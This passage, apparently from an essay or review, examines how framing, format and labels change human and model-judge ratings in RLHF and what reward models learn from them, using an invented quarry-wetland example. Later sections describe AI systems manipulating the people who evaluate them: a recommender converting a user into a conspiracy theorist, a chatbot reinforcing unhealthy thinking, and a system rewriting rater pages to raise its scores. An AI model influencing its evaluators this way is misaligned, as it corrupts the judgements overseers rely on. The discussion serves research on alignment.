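*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) compared how people rate AI replies when they read them and when they hear them. The study took 100 prompts from PRISM, a collection of scored conversations, each with two replies from language models, and recorded every reply in a synthetic voice. It randomly assigned people to read or hear the replies. For each prompt, they scored both replies on a slider from 1 to 100 that hid the number, then chose one or called a tie. After exclusions, 94 people remained, and each reply had eight to ten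 scores in each format.

When readers chose a winner, their scores for the two replies differed by an average of 41.7 points (median 34), compared with 27.9 (median 20) for listeners. A developer who discarded every pair with a gap under 30 points as too close to call would keep most of the readers' choices of a winner and lose most of the listeners'.

It is less clear whether the format changes which reply raters prefer. The average scores of readers and listeners favoured the same reply on 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. But when the researchers randomly split the raters within one format into halves, on a subset of 30 prompts, the two halves favoured the same reply only 54 to 56 per cent of the time. Full panels are less noisy, and the usual correction for panel size suggests that two full panels using the same format would agree a little under 60 per cent of the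 time. The agreement between readers and listeners is within sampling error of that, so it does not show that speech reversed anyone's preferences.

Broukhim and colleagues' analysis of score differences gives better evidence. For each rater and prompt, they subtracted one reply's score from the other's. Hearing the replies moved this difference by 1.7 points on average, which chance could explain. But a statistical model that let the effect vary by prompt fitted significantly better, with typical shifts of about 13 points in either direction. Shifts of that size would reverse the order wherever the two replies' scores were close, though the analysis does not show on how many prompts this happened.

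The largest disagreements between readers and listeners suggest why their ratings differ. Asked for an interesting fact about fish, one model gave three facts and the other gave one. Readers preferred the three facts, 82.2 to 47.8, but listeners preferred the single fact, 90.7 to 58.2. Another reply recommended something to watch, then trailed off into invented dialogue. Readers rated it about the same as the competing reply, but listeners gave it 33.7 and the competing reply 75.2. Listeners, unlike readers, can't skip the nonsense. The researchers picked these cases out of 100 because the gaps were extreme, so a second panel would probably find smaller gaps.

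If a spoken reply is a different outcome from a written one, listeners and readers are right to disagree. That seems fair for the invented dialogue. But a developer who trains a talking assistant on ratings of text, which Broukhim and colleagues describe as the standard way to get preference data for speech, would then be using valuations of one outcome for another.

### Naming the author

Authorship labels provide a cleaner test because the words and the way people receive them both stay fixed. In 2024 Tiffany Zhu, William Yang Wang and colleagues had people judge rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive writing by humans and by AI. Without labels, people could not tell the two apart. With labels, they strongly favoured whatever was labelled "human", even when the researchers swapped the labels. Swapping the labels therefore reversed which text people preferred, but since they could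 hardly tell the texts apart, almost any cue might have changed their preference.

Labels naming the source of a text affect ratings less when one text is clearly better. In 2023 Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline reported that people who did not know the source rated AI-written persuasive content above the work of human experts. Revealing the source narrowed the gap without reversing it, mainly because people rated the experts' work higher once they knew experts had written it. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message about public policy, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. Nearly everyone believed the label, but it made no significant difference to how accurate they found the message or how much it changed their views.

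People's preferences need not follow their guesses about authorship. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) paired real answers from question-and-answer sites with AI answers that a program had revised to explain less. People preferred the revised AI answer in 67.4 per cent of pairs, although they more often took the real answer to be the human one. The comparison did not vary authorship labels, so it cannot show how a label would have affected preferences.

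Whether an authorship label should matter depends on what the rater is valuing. Someone may reasonably care whether a friend wrote a condolence letter herself. But if a rater is judging whether a summary is accurate, its author is at most a clue, and a false label can mislead the rater.

### Model judges

Developers often replace human raters with language models, which are cheap and do not get tired, but the format of the question can still change the ratings. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with four open models as judges. They recorded which of two replies a judge preferred, rewrote the losing reply to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering, and asked again. Judges switched to the rewritten reply in about 35 per cent of cases when they compared the two side by side, and in about 9 per cent when they scored each separately.

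In this experiment, the researchers altered one reply in ways meant to leave its quality unchanged, but the replies were open-ended, so nobody can check exactly whether they succeeded. A second test had a firmer standard, because judges assessed only whether the replies followed the formatting instructions, and both replies in each pair followed all of them. Judges gave identical scores to between 85 and 93 per cent of the pairs, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent when comparing the same pairs directly. Comparison seems to have pushed the judges to find a difference and settle for an irrelevant one. Scoring also has a weakness, because a judge that gives most replies the same score will seldom change its verdict, even when it should.

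These results favour scores, whereas the experts' judgements of paintings favoured choices. The findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things. When comparing, Zhao's experts agreed more and Tripathi's judges were more easily distracted. One format can have both effects, since raters who are all swayed by the same flattering phrase will agree with one another.

Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, kept the texts unchanged. They tested Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider, three models that return a choice or a score without written reasoning. The models made 702,000 judgements of how funny, helpful or well summarised 9,000 items were. In one condition, a note above each text gave the share of previous readers who had supposedly preferred it, 80 per cent for one text and 20 per cent for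 the other. The researchers told the model to judge only the texts, then swapped the notes. The table shows how often the model picked a different text after the swap and, after the slash, how often it did so when the researchers repeated an unchanged request.

| Task | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 22.0% / 3.2% | 10.1% / 3.0% | 40.4% / 0.1% |
| Helpfulness | 18.3% / 2.6% | 9.7% / 3.2% | 27.1% / 0% |
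| Summaries | 16.2% / 1.7% | 12.5% / 2.7% | 34.2% / 0% |

Each change of selection counts as a reversal. Perplexity Decider hardly ever reversed its selection when the same request was repeated, but it was the easiest of the three judges to sway with an invented endorsement. A developer who tested the judges by asking the same question twice would have picked it as the most reliable.

The effects of other changes varied with the model and the task. Swapping the labels "human" and "AI" changed Clef Flash's choice on 39.5 per cent of summary pairs but had almost no effect on its judgements of helpfulness. When asked which of two replies was worse, Clef Flash often seemed to miss the change of question, and on 68 per cent of the helpfulness pairs it named the same reply as both the better and the worse.

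Authorship labels moved scores by at most 1.6 points on a 100-point range. Replacing a four-level humour scale with a seven-level one lowered Jev's scores by 7.6 points but barely changed the order of the texts, and the correlation between Jev's rankings under different scales was never below 0.96. Clef Flash's rankings of summaries were less stable, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. When scores shift but their order doesn't, a developer who ranks outputs is little affected, but one who accepts everything above a fixed score can get quite different results.

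Three specialised models are a narrow sample, and general chatbots may respond differently, though the models that accepted false claims about their own earlier choices were general ones. This evidence suggests that replacing human raters with models removes much of the day-to-day inconsistency but leaves the effects of presentation in place. Those effects are easier to find in models because a model keeps no memory of its last answer. A researcher can show it 24 versions of one pair and repeat the original version four more times, as Agrawal and Mamidi did, which would be impractical with human raters. Agrawal and Mamidi could also check the models' choices against human preferences. People have no settled preferences about the engineered wetland, so a model's consistent score of 72 would be little evidence of what anyone would think of living beside it.

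### What a reward model learns from an unrecorded frame

A reward model usually does not receive the wording of the rater's instructions, the order of the replies or the label above them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for any information that affects people's answers but is not given to the reward model. Its main example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of the users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. The reward model receives only people's choices, which tend to favor other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, and this seriously harms the few who need it. Hidden context can also be the day of the week, a rater's momentary error or the criterion she was applying, and the frame of a question fits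 the definition equally well.

They prove that if a developer fits the Bradley-Terry formula to an unlimited supply of such answers, with every pair of options compared equally often, the fitted model ranks the options by their *Borda count*. This measure, named after a voting rule, is the average share of comparisons that an option wins.

The town's three proposals for the quarry show how this can go wrong. Half the raters read pages that open with clean water (frame 1), and the other half read pages that open with untried species (frame 2). Every rater knows how much she values each proposal as her page presents it, and she always chooses the one she values more. The numbers are invented.

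| Proposal | Value in frame 1 | Value in frame 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: engineered wetland | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B: ordinary wetland | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| C: playing field | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A has by far the highest mean. In the comparisons, though, A beats both B and C in frame 1 and loses to both in frame 2, while B beats C in both frames. B therefore wins 75 per cent of its comparisons, A wins 50 per cent and C wins 25 per cent, so the fitted model ranks B first.

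The best-fitting values are about 0.76 for B, 0 for A and −0.76 for C. With these, the formula makes the following predictions:

| Comparison | Raters' actual choices | The formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 50% | 68% |
| A over C | 50% | 68% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted formula gets every pair wrong, though it matches each proposal's total number of wins, as it always does. A single number for each proposal cannot represent A drawing with both of the others while B always beats C, so the fit spreads the error across all three pairs.

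The choices don't reflect A's large value in frame 1 because a choice records only which option the rater valued more. A rater who values A at 10 and B at 1 counts as much as one who values B at 2 and A at 0. If the developer had asked these raters for scores and fitted them by least squares, he would have recovered the mean values and ranked A first, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show. He would then have one reward model that favours the engineered wetland and another that favours the ordinary one, even though each rater's scores agreed with her choices.

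B's lead also depends on what else is on the list. A and B tie if the playing field is removed. They also tie if the developer keeps it and adds a fourth proposal worth 5 in frame 1 and −1 in frame 2, because A always beats the new proposal and B beats it half the time. Neither change alters anyone's opinion of the two wetlands. Raters could exploit this dependence on the list if they understood it. If everyone who read about clean water falsely claimed to prefer the playing field to the ordinary wetland, all three original proposals would tie, which is a better result for A than if they had told the truth. The same paper points out that such incentives arise whenever a model pools the choices of people who disagree.

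Collecting more answers does not help. With 100 answers to each comparison, A might beat B 55 times by luck. With a million, the split will be almost exactly even, and the model will favor B more consistently. The theorem assumes unlimited answers, so extra data move the model toward the ranking the theorem describes.

The developer can change either ranking by changing how many copies of each frame it sends out. The mean puts A first if more than 18 per cent of raters read frame 1, while the comparisons put A first only if more than 67 per cent do. Treating the mean as the correct ranking would be reasonable if the frames stood for two groups of residents, say people who swim in the quarry and people who fish in the river. The town could then want to know how much each group stands to gain or lose, and the size of each group would be a fact about the town. But these frames are only two ways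 of opening a page.

Taking the mean also assumes that the 10 from frame 1 and the 2 from frame 2 are in the same unit. The opening about clean water may have raised A's value, or it may have led raters to use bigger numbers. If the page created the valuation, A had no earlier value for the average to recover. Averaging 10 and 0 gives 5, a value no rater held under either page.

### Recording the frame or modelling the spread

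A developer can record which page each rater read and give that to the reward model along with the proposal. The model will then learn that A comes first in frame 1 and last in frame 2, and the developer will know that the ranking depends on the page, which the pooled data concealed. Even a little of this information may help. In 2025 Ali Shirali and colleagues found that a developer training on answers from different types of user needs some information about the raters to find what is best on average, and that a small amount already improves the result.

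If he has no record, he may be able to infer part of it. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each output a range of possible scores instead of a single number. In the quarry data, A draws with both B and C, although B always beats C. No single value for A could produce that, so a model that allows for spread should give A a wide range and the others narrow ones. The researchers tried the method on a public dataset that mixes two kinds of comparison. Raters had favoured helpful replies in one and refusals of harmful requests in the other. Without labels for the two kinds, the model detected the mixture and gave wider ranges where the two aims conflicted. When the researchers marked replies down for a wide spread, the model became much less likely to favour harmful replies to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get round a chatbot's safety training.

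Such a cautious rule would also change the quarry decision. If the town judges each proposal by its worse frame, A and C get 0 and B gets 1, so the ordinary wetland wins. That may be sensible for a project that nobody can undo, but the town would still be deciding how to treat A's spread, which the answers don't determine.

Both remedies rely on strong assumptions. To record a frame, the developer has to know which features of the question matter and vary them. If every rater reads the same page, the model cannot learn how that page affects ratings. Some influences, such as which concern a rater happened to think of first, cannot be recorded. In 2024 Sriyash Poddar and colleagues trained a reward model to infer a rater's hidden preferences from a few of her earlier choices, but this works only for hidden influences that stay the same from one question to the next, such as her income, and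 not for those that change, such as the wording of a page.

A wide spread of responses can also have several causes. Raters may split evenly over A because the town is divided, because two wordings push them in opposite directions, or because they choose at random. The developer cannot tell which from their choices alone.

Even if both pages are recorded and A's value is known under each, the trained system will one day propose a wetland that no rater has seen. The reward model can't score it without a frame. Someone has to choose that frame, and the raters' answers don't determine which one to use.

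## Helping raters form a judgement, and which judgement should count

Developers cannot question raters without some frame, but they can choose the frame deliberately. Gregory and colleagues reached the same conclusion about environmental surveys, where people may have no dollar value to report. Survey designers should therefore help people build a value they can defend, rather than try to uncover an existing one. Gregory and colleagues' method comes from *multiattribute utility theory*, a branch of decision analysis. It replaces one hard question about a whole outcome with many easier questions about its parts.

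### Building a score from its parts

The first step is to list what matters. Gregory and colleagues suggest convening three to ten groups of three to seven people, chosen to cover the range of opinion, from environmental campaigners to the chamber of commerce. Experts tell the groups what effects the project would have, and the groups say which ones they care about, until everyone accepts one list as complete. For the quarry, suppose the list is clean water, safety from escaped animals, and native wildlife.

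The analyst then chooses a measure for each item and fixes its worst and best plausible levels, which score 0 and 100. An ecologist estimates the level each plan would reach on each measure, and a resident says how good each level is. The figures below are invented and assume that each score rises evenly from the worst level to the best.

| What matters | Measure | Scores 0 | Scores 100 | Engineered wetland | Ordinary wetland |
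|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean water | Metals removed | 0% | 100% | 90% (90 points) | 40% (40 points) |
| Safety | Chance of an escape | 20% | 0% | 10% (50 points) | 0% (100 points) |
| Native wildlife | Native species after ten years | 0 | 50 | 10 (20 points) | 40 (80 points) |

Next come the trade-offs. The resident compares going from 0 to 100 on one item with going from 0 to 100 on another. Suppose she says that the full improvement in water is worth twice the full improvement in safety, which is worth twice the full improvement in wildlife. The weights are then 4, 2 and 1, and the engineered wetland wins:

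Engineered: (4 × 90 + 2 × 50 + 1 × 20) / 7 = 68.6

Ordinary: (4 × 40 + 2 × 100 + 1 × 80) / 7 = 62.9

Adding the parts like this is valid only if the value of one item does not depend on the level of another. If she says that native birds matter to her only where the place sustains itself, the analyst's list probably omits something she cares about, such as what she means by "natural".

The analyst also checks the rater's answers against each other. Her first two answers imply that water is worth four times as much as wildlife. If she says three times when he asks her directly, she has to change one of the three answers.

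| Answer she changes | Weights (water, safety, wildlife) | Engineered | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water against wildlife, from 3 times to 4 | 4, 2, 1 | 68.6 | 62.9 |
| Water against safety, from 2 times to 1.5 | 3, 2, 1 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Safety against wildlife, from 2 times to 1.5 | 3, 1.5, 1 | 66.4 | 63.6 |

The check shows that her answers contradict each other, but not which one she should give up. Each possible repair changes one answer by the same ratio, raising it by a third or lowering it by a quarter, so she cannot choose between them by looking for the smallest change. Two of the three repairs favour the engineered wetland, and the third favours the ordinary one.

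Finally, the analyst varies the numbers to see which of them affect the result. With safety at 2 and wildlife at 1, the plans tie when water is weighted 3.2, so the town should spend its time on that weight. Gregory and colleagues would also use this step to reduce disagreement, by asking each group whether it could accept small changes that would bring its total closer to the others'. That may be good politics, but the analyst would have produced some of the resulting agreement.

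The method has clear advantages over asking for one number. A person who must score 2,000 dead fish and 4,000 dead fish separately can hardly ignore the quantity, as respondents did in the bird survey. The analyst can also leave out considerations that ought not to count. Gregory and colleagues give the example of who caused the pollution, which was legally irrelevant to the value of the damage under the American law they had in mind. A developer could likewise leave out who wrote the plan.

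Carenini and Poole (2002), in *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, describe a school of decision analysis that tells people to settle their values before they look at the options, so that the options do not frame the values. Novel outcomes make this hard to do. Before the planning system proposed its wetland, no resident would have thought to list safety from an untried filter feeder. The groups have to reopen the list once they have seen the plan, and by then the plan is influencing what they add.

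### A building code, and whether it steadies answers

Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, extended the architectural comparison by proposing a "building code". It describes faults that can arise while people construct a preference and gives guidelines for reducing them. One fault, as Carenini and Poole report, is that people avoid trade-offs between things they care about. The remedies include showing people the weights their own judgements imply and using *swing weights*, which make them consider the range of each item when they weigh it.

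A rating of importance is not enough to rank the plans unless it refers to a specific range. If the analyst decides that the worst plausible chance of an escape is 10 per cent, not 20, the engineered wetland scores 0 for safety. The full improvement in safety is also half as large, so the weight on safety should fall from 2 to 1, and the engineered wetland keeps its lead. But a resident who feels that safety is "half as important as water" may leave the weight at 2, and then the ordinary wetland wins by 440 points to 380 before dividing by 7.

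Payne and colleagues add that the right elicitation procedure depends on its purpose. An elicitor who wants to predict what people will do should copy the setting in which they will decide, including any biases it introduces, while one who wants to help people decide well should remove those biases. RLHF mixes the two purposes, because developers train the reward model to predict raters' quick answers and then use it to decide what the system should produce.

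The mixture is risky because raters take shortcuts. A hurried rater may reject any plan with a risk of escape without considering the water. A reward model fitted to her choices will then give escape an enormous weight, although she might accept a small risk for much cleaner water if asked to compare them. Carenini and Poole argue that we can infer a person's values from her choices only if we know what strategy she used. They also warn against asking fewer questions, even when a computer can infer the remaining answers from similar people. The computer might find the right weights, but a person who never worked through the trade-offs may not understand or accept advice based on them.

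There is little evidence that these methods make answers more stable. When Gregory and colleagues wrote, they knew of nobody who had used multiattribute methods to put a money value on the environment. They cite a 1975 study by Peter Gardiner and Ward Edwards as encouraging evidence that such methods reduce disagreement between polarised groups, and they call for more research. Fischhoff's better-specified questions about a river clean-up had only mixed success.

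Even a successful test would be hard to interpret. Suppose a person's score for each part of the wetland varies by 15 points from month to month, independently of the others, while her weights stay fixed. Her total will vary by only about 10 points, because the errors partly cancel. A total built from parts can therefore look steadier than a single overall score without being any closer to what she values.

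### Teaching people to fit the formula

A developer can also keep the same formula and influence how raters judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid to reach a goal. They taught participants how many points everything in the game was worth, then had them watch pairs of short clips and choose the better path.

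The study mainly compares two formulas for how people choose. Under *partial return*, the usual assumption in RLHF, people prefer the clip that collects more points. Under *regret*, they prefer the clip that gives up fewer achievable points. In an invented example, each move costs 1 point, a coin is worth 1, the goal is worth 50, and the vehicle starts six moves away. In clip A, it collects three coins in three moves and ends seven moves from the goal. In clip B, it drives three moves straight towards the goal. A has scored 0 points and B has scored −3, so partial return favours A. But A can finish with at most 43 points and B with 44, so regret favours B.

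The researchers tried three ways of influencing people's choices. In the first, they displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the figure. In the second, they trained people to calculate one of the two, with a worked example and practice. In the third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table shows the share of people's choices that each formula predicted correctly.

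| What the researchers changed | Partial return: control group | Partial return: influenced group | Regret: control group | Regret: influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figure | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people, same game | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people, then switched to a new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changed the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

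Displaying the figure and training people in the same game both had large effects. Rewording the question brought choices significantly closer to partial return but had no such effect for regret, which already described people fairly well. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the vehicle at random, a question meant to encourage a third formula significantly shifted choices towards regret instead. The first experiment had about 40 people in each group and the others had only nine or ten, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

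Better fit usually led to better reward models, meaning that a vehicle following the learned rewards more often drove almost perfectly. The exception was partial return. People trained in it followed it much more closely than the control group, but reward models fitted to their answers with that formula often failed to produce good driving. The researchers found that the clips had lacked certain informative comparisons, and adding 50 artificial ones helped.

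Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people express their preferences without changing the underlying values. That claim is reasonable for the game, because the researchers had set the values themselves and excluded anyone who failed to understand them. The new questions can also be seen as asking for different facts. In the researchers' lottery example, people asked about outcomes would say that winning is better than losing, and people asked about decisions would say that buying a ticket is a bad decision. Both answers are true, and a developer learns more from having both.

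Their own survey makes the claim harder to accept for the trained groups. After the switch to a new game, people rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.6 for those taught regret and 4.8 for those taught partial return. Yet partial return predicted 86 per cent of its group's choices, while regret predicted only 73 per cent. Partial return was easier to calculate, which probably explains the gap. Still, the group that agreed less with its rule followed it more closely, which looks more like following instructions than expressing a preference.

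Nobody has assigned points to the wetland. If a developer trained raters to give clean water four times the weight of wildlife, their choices would become consistent and would fit his formula better, but he would have manufactured the valuation and would have no true values to check it against.

### Treating the error-free answer as the true one

Many behavioural economists want a better standard than people's stated preferences. They treat inconsistent answers as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have preferred if she had reasoned correctly, a procedure known as *preference purification*. This works well when something other than her answers shows what the mistake was. For example, if someone asks $3 for a card worth exactly $2 because she misunderstood the rules of the sale, an economist can safely conclude that she values the card at $2.

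It becomes doubtful when nothing outside a rater's answers can show that she is wrong. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, accepts that it is a mistake to judge identical options differently because of how they are described, but denies that constructing preferences is irrational in general. People often lack a complete and stable ranking of what they want, and she argues that this is rational.

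Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that purifying preferences requires a peculiar picture of people, in which each person is a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. The economist must get past the shell, but nobody has observed the inner agent, and the evidence for its preferences consists of answers that came through the shell.

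Suppose the rater knows all the facts and makes no errors in reasoning, but still scores the wetland 72 when the page says "restoring" and 55 when it says "replacing". An economist can't settle on one score by correcting her errors, because there are none to correct. To call either score the true one, or to place the true score somewhere between them, he has to assume that she has an underlying score that no wording has affected.

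The philosopher Daniel Hausman commented on the paper. In their reply, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledged that he did not fully endorse the approach they were attacking. A later defence, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, tries to do without the inner agent. It distinguishes *procedural rationality*, which concerns how a person reasons, from *structural rationality*, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On this view, a purified preference is the one she would have if her attitudes were coherent, and it need not belong to a hidden reasoner.

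This answers the charge of inventing a second person, but the resident's weights still pose a difficulty. Her three trade-offs can be made coherent in three ways, one of which reversed the ranking of the wetlands. Requiring coherence rules out her original set of answers but doesn't determine which set should replace it. Purification gives a definite result only where her other attitudes leave a single sensible way to revise her answers.

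### Reflection, agreement and experience

A developer who gives up on finding the error-free answer still has to decide which of a rater's answers to use. He might show her the conflict, explain what caused it and record the answer she endorses. This respects her judgement and sometimes works. Kahneman's theatre-goers recognised one answer as their own, though people facing the two versions of the disease problem did not.

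A person's endorsement of an influence is a poor guide when the influence has changed that person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. Before any exposure, Bob wants never to see them, even if he later becomes a believer. If he becomes a believer, he wants always to see them, even if he later stops believing. Each version of Bob has considered the other's position and rejected it. Most people would side with the unexposed Bob because they distrust how the believer came to his views, but a test of endorsement does not examine how views were formed.

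Another standard is to count only preferences that stay the same across formats. If the rater puts the engineered wetland above the polluted quarry when scoring, when choosing and under both wordings, the developer keeps that ranking. If the formats disagree about the two wetlands, he records no ranking between them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that a single number cannot represent missing rankings like this, but partial orderings and ranges of values can. The drawback is that this standard gives no ranking for close decisions, which are the ones the town wanted advice on.

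After training, a rater's answers can agree with one another even if she has no view of her own. If she has learned to give water four times the weight of wildlife, she will apply that rule whether the developer asks for a score or a choice, so her answers will agree. Someone who sees only the agreement would credit her with a firm valuation of the wetland.

The third candidate is what people think after living with the outcome. By then they know how the place smells and whether the filter feeder has escaped, which no written description could have told them. But experience also gives people new likes and dislikes. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it brings him no happiness. If he became one, he would dislike it. If that later judgement is the one that counts, his assistant should not encourage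 him. Yet he never supposed that poetry would make him happy, so his later dislike does not show that his ambition was a mistake.

Experience also comes too late to guide the choice. The town will build only one plan, so nobody can say what living with the other would have been like. People who have grown used to the engineered wetland may praise it just as they would have praised anything else built there.

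### Systems that influence the people who judge them

These standards matter more once an AI system can affect the judgement by which its developer scores it. The usual framework for reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the person's *cognitive state*, θ, change over time and allow the system's actions to change it. Cognitive state covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, anything that affects how she evaluates what happens. A developer must then say which θ evaluates each step. Two natural choices are

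Real-time reward = Σ_t R(step t, judged by θ_t)

Initial reward = Σ_t R(step t, judged by θ_0)

where θ_t is the person's state at the time and θ_0 is her state at the start.

Bob rates his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 and each later one at 100, because by then he has changed. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to him. Over three steps, exposing him every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises real-time reward will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objected at first. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a similar incentive, because their reward counts each click according to the user's preferences at the time.

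Initial reward avoids this only if Bob starts out unexposed. If he is already a believer when the developer learns his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Their example is a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns.

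The same difficulty arises without manipulation when a resident's taste for the wetland changes. Suppose she values living beside the engineered wetland at 40 for the first ten years and at 80 after that, and would value living beside the ordinary wetland at 65 throughout.

| Judgement used | Engineered | Ordinary | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her present view | 40 | 65 | Ordinary |
| Her view at the time, averaged over 20 years | 60 | 65 | Ordinary |
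| Her view at the time, averaged over 40 years | 70 | 65 | Engineered |
| Her view after ten years | 80 | 65 | Engineered |

A planner who averages her views over time has to choose how far ahead to look, and that choice determines which plan she ranks highest. Carroll and colleagues find that shortening the period over which a system optimises can reduce some undesirable influence on people but can also create other incentives to influence them.

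Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining success when preferences change. Each one either allowed influence that seems objectionable or was so cautious that it recommended doing nothing in many settings. They also show that the same mathematical problem can describe harmful or welcome influence. The numbers that describe Bob's conversion could also describe a change that he and everyone else would be glad of, so a developer cannot use the formula to decide which judgement has authority. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose tastes are changing without any theory of how to do it.

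Their examples concern preferences that a person holds and then changes. A preference formed during elicitation is more open to influence, because the system may write the page the rater uses to form it. Suppose a page that stresses how well the wetland sustains itself makes her more likely to decide that this is what "natural" means. In the earlier calculation, raising that chance from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the wetland's value from 60 to 68. A system trained on her scores could gain those eight points by changing the page, without changing the wetland or stating anything false.

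### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences should be the target at all. They argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and from values that a single scale may not capture. They think learning a reward function suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to put everything they care about on one scale. They argue that a system with a broader job should follow the standards that suit its role, as a good assistant would. The people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

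The planning system's role resembles that of a restoration consultant. The town might require it to disclose any untried species and the estimated chance of escape, to describe an ordinary alternative in equal detail, and to propose nothing irreversible without a public hearing. A rater could check the first two requirements by reading the proposal, without knowing how much she values the wetland. These norms would limit what the system may do, but both wetlands might meet them, and the residents would still have to value the outcomes and choose between them by a vote.

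This proposal also gives a reason to change the question raters answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise current methods for conflating whether an output meets a particular standard with whether a person prefers it all things considered. Raters may conflate the two as well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Lauren Treiman and others in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. A developer who asks only "Which do you prefer?" cannot tell whether a rater is reporting her own taste or the standard she thinks the system should learn.

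The arguments for norms have attracted support. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), who compare RLHF to an incomplete contract, also look to social and contractual frameworks for guidance that individual ratings do not supply. But the case for norms rests mostly on argument. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a critical review and research agenda, and do not claim a decisive argument for any one thesis.

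Norms also have to come from people's answers to questions, so they have part of the same problem. Harmfulness is closer to a shared standard than to a personal taste, yet raters' harm scores for the request about overriding a nuclear reactor shifted with its wording. New outcomes make standards harder to apply, too. The town would have to decide, for example, whether a seemingly clear rule against irreversible changes covers a filter feeder that cannot breed outside the quarry but has become the main food of the local herons. The people who wrote the rule weren't thinking of anything like this, so they would have to decide what they meant by "irreversible" after the system had proposed the animal.
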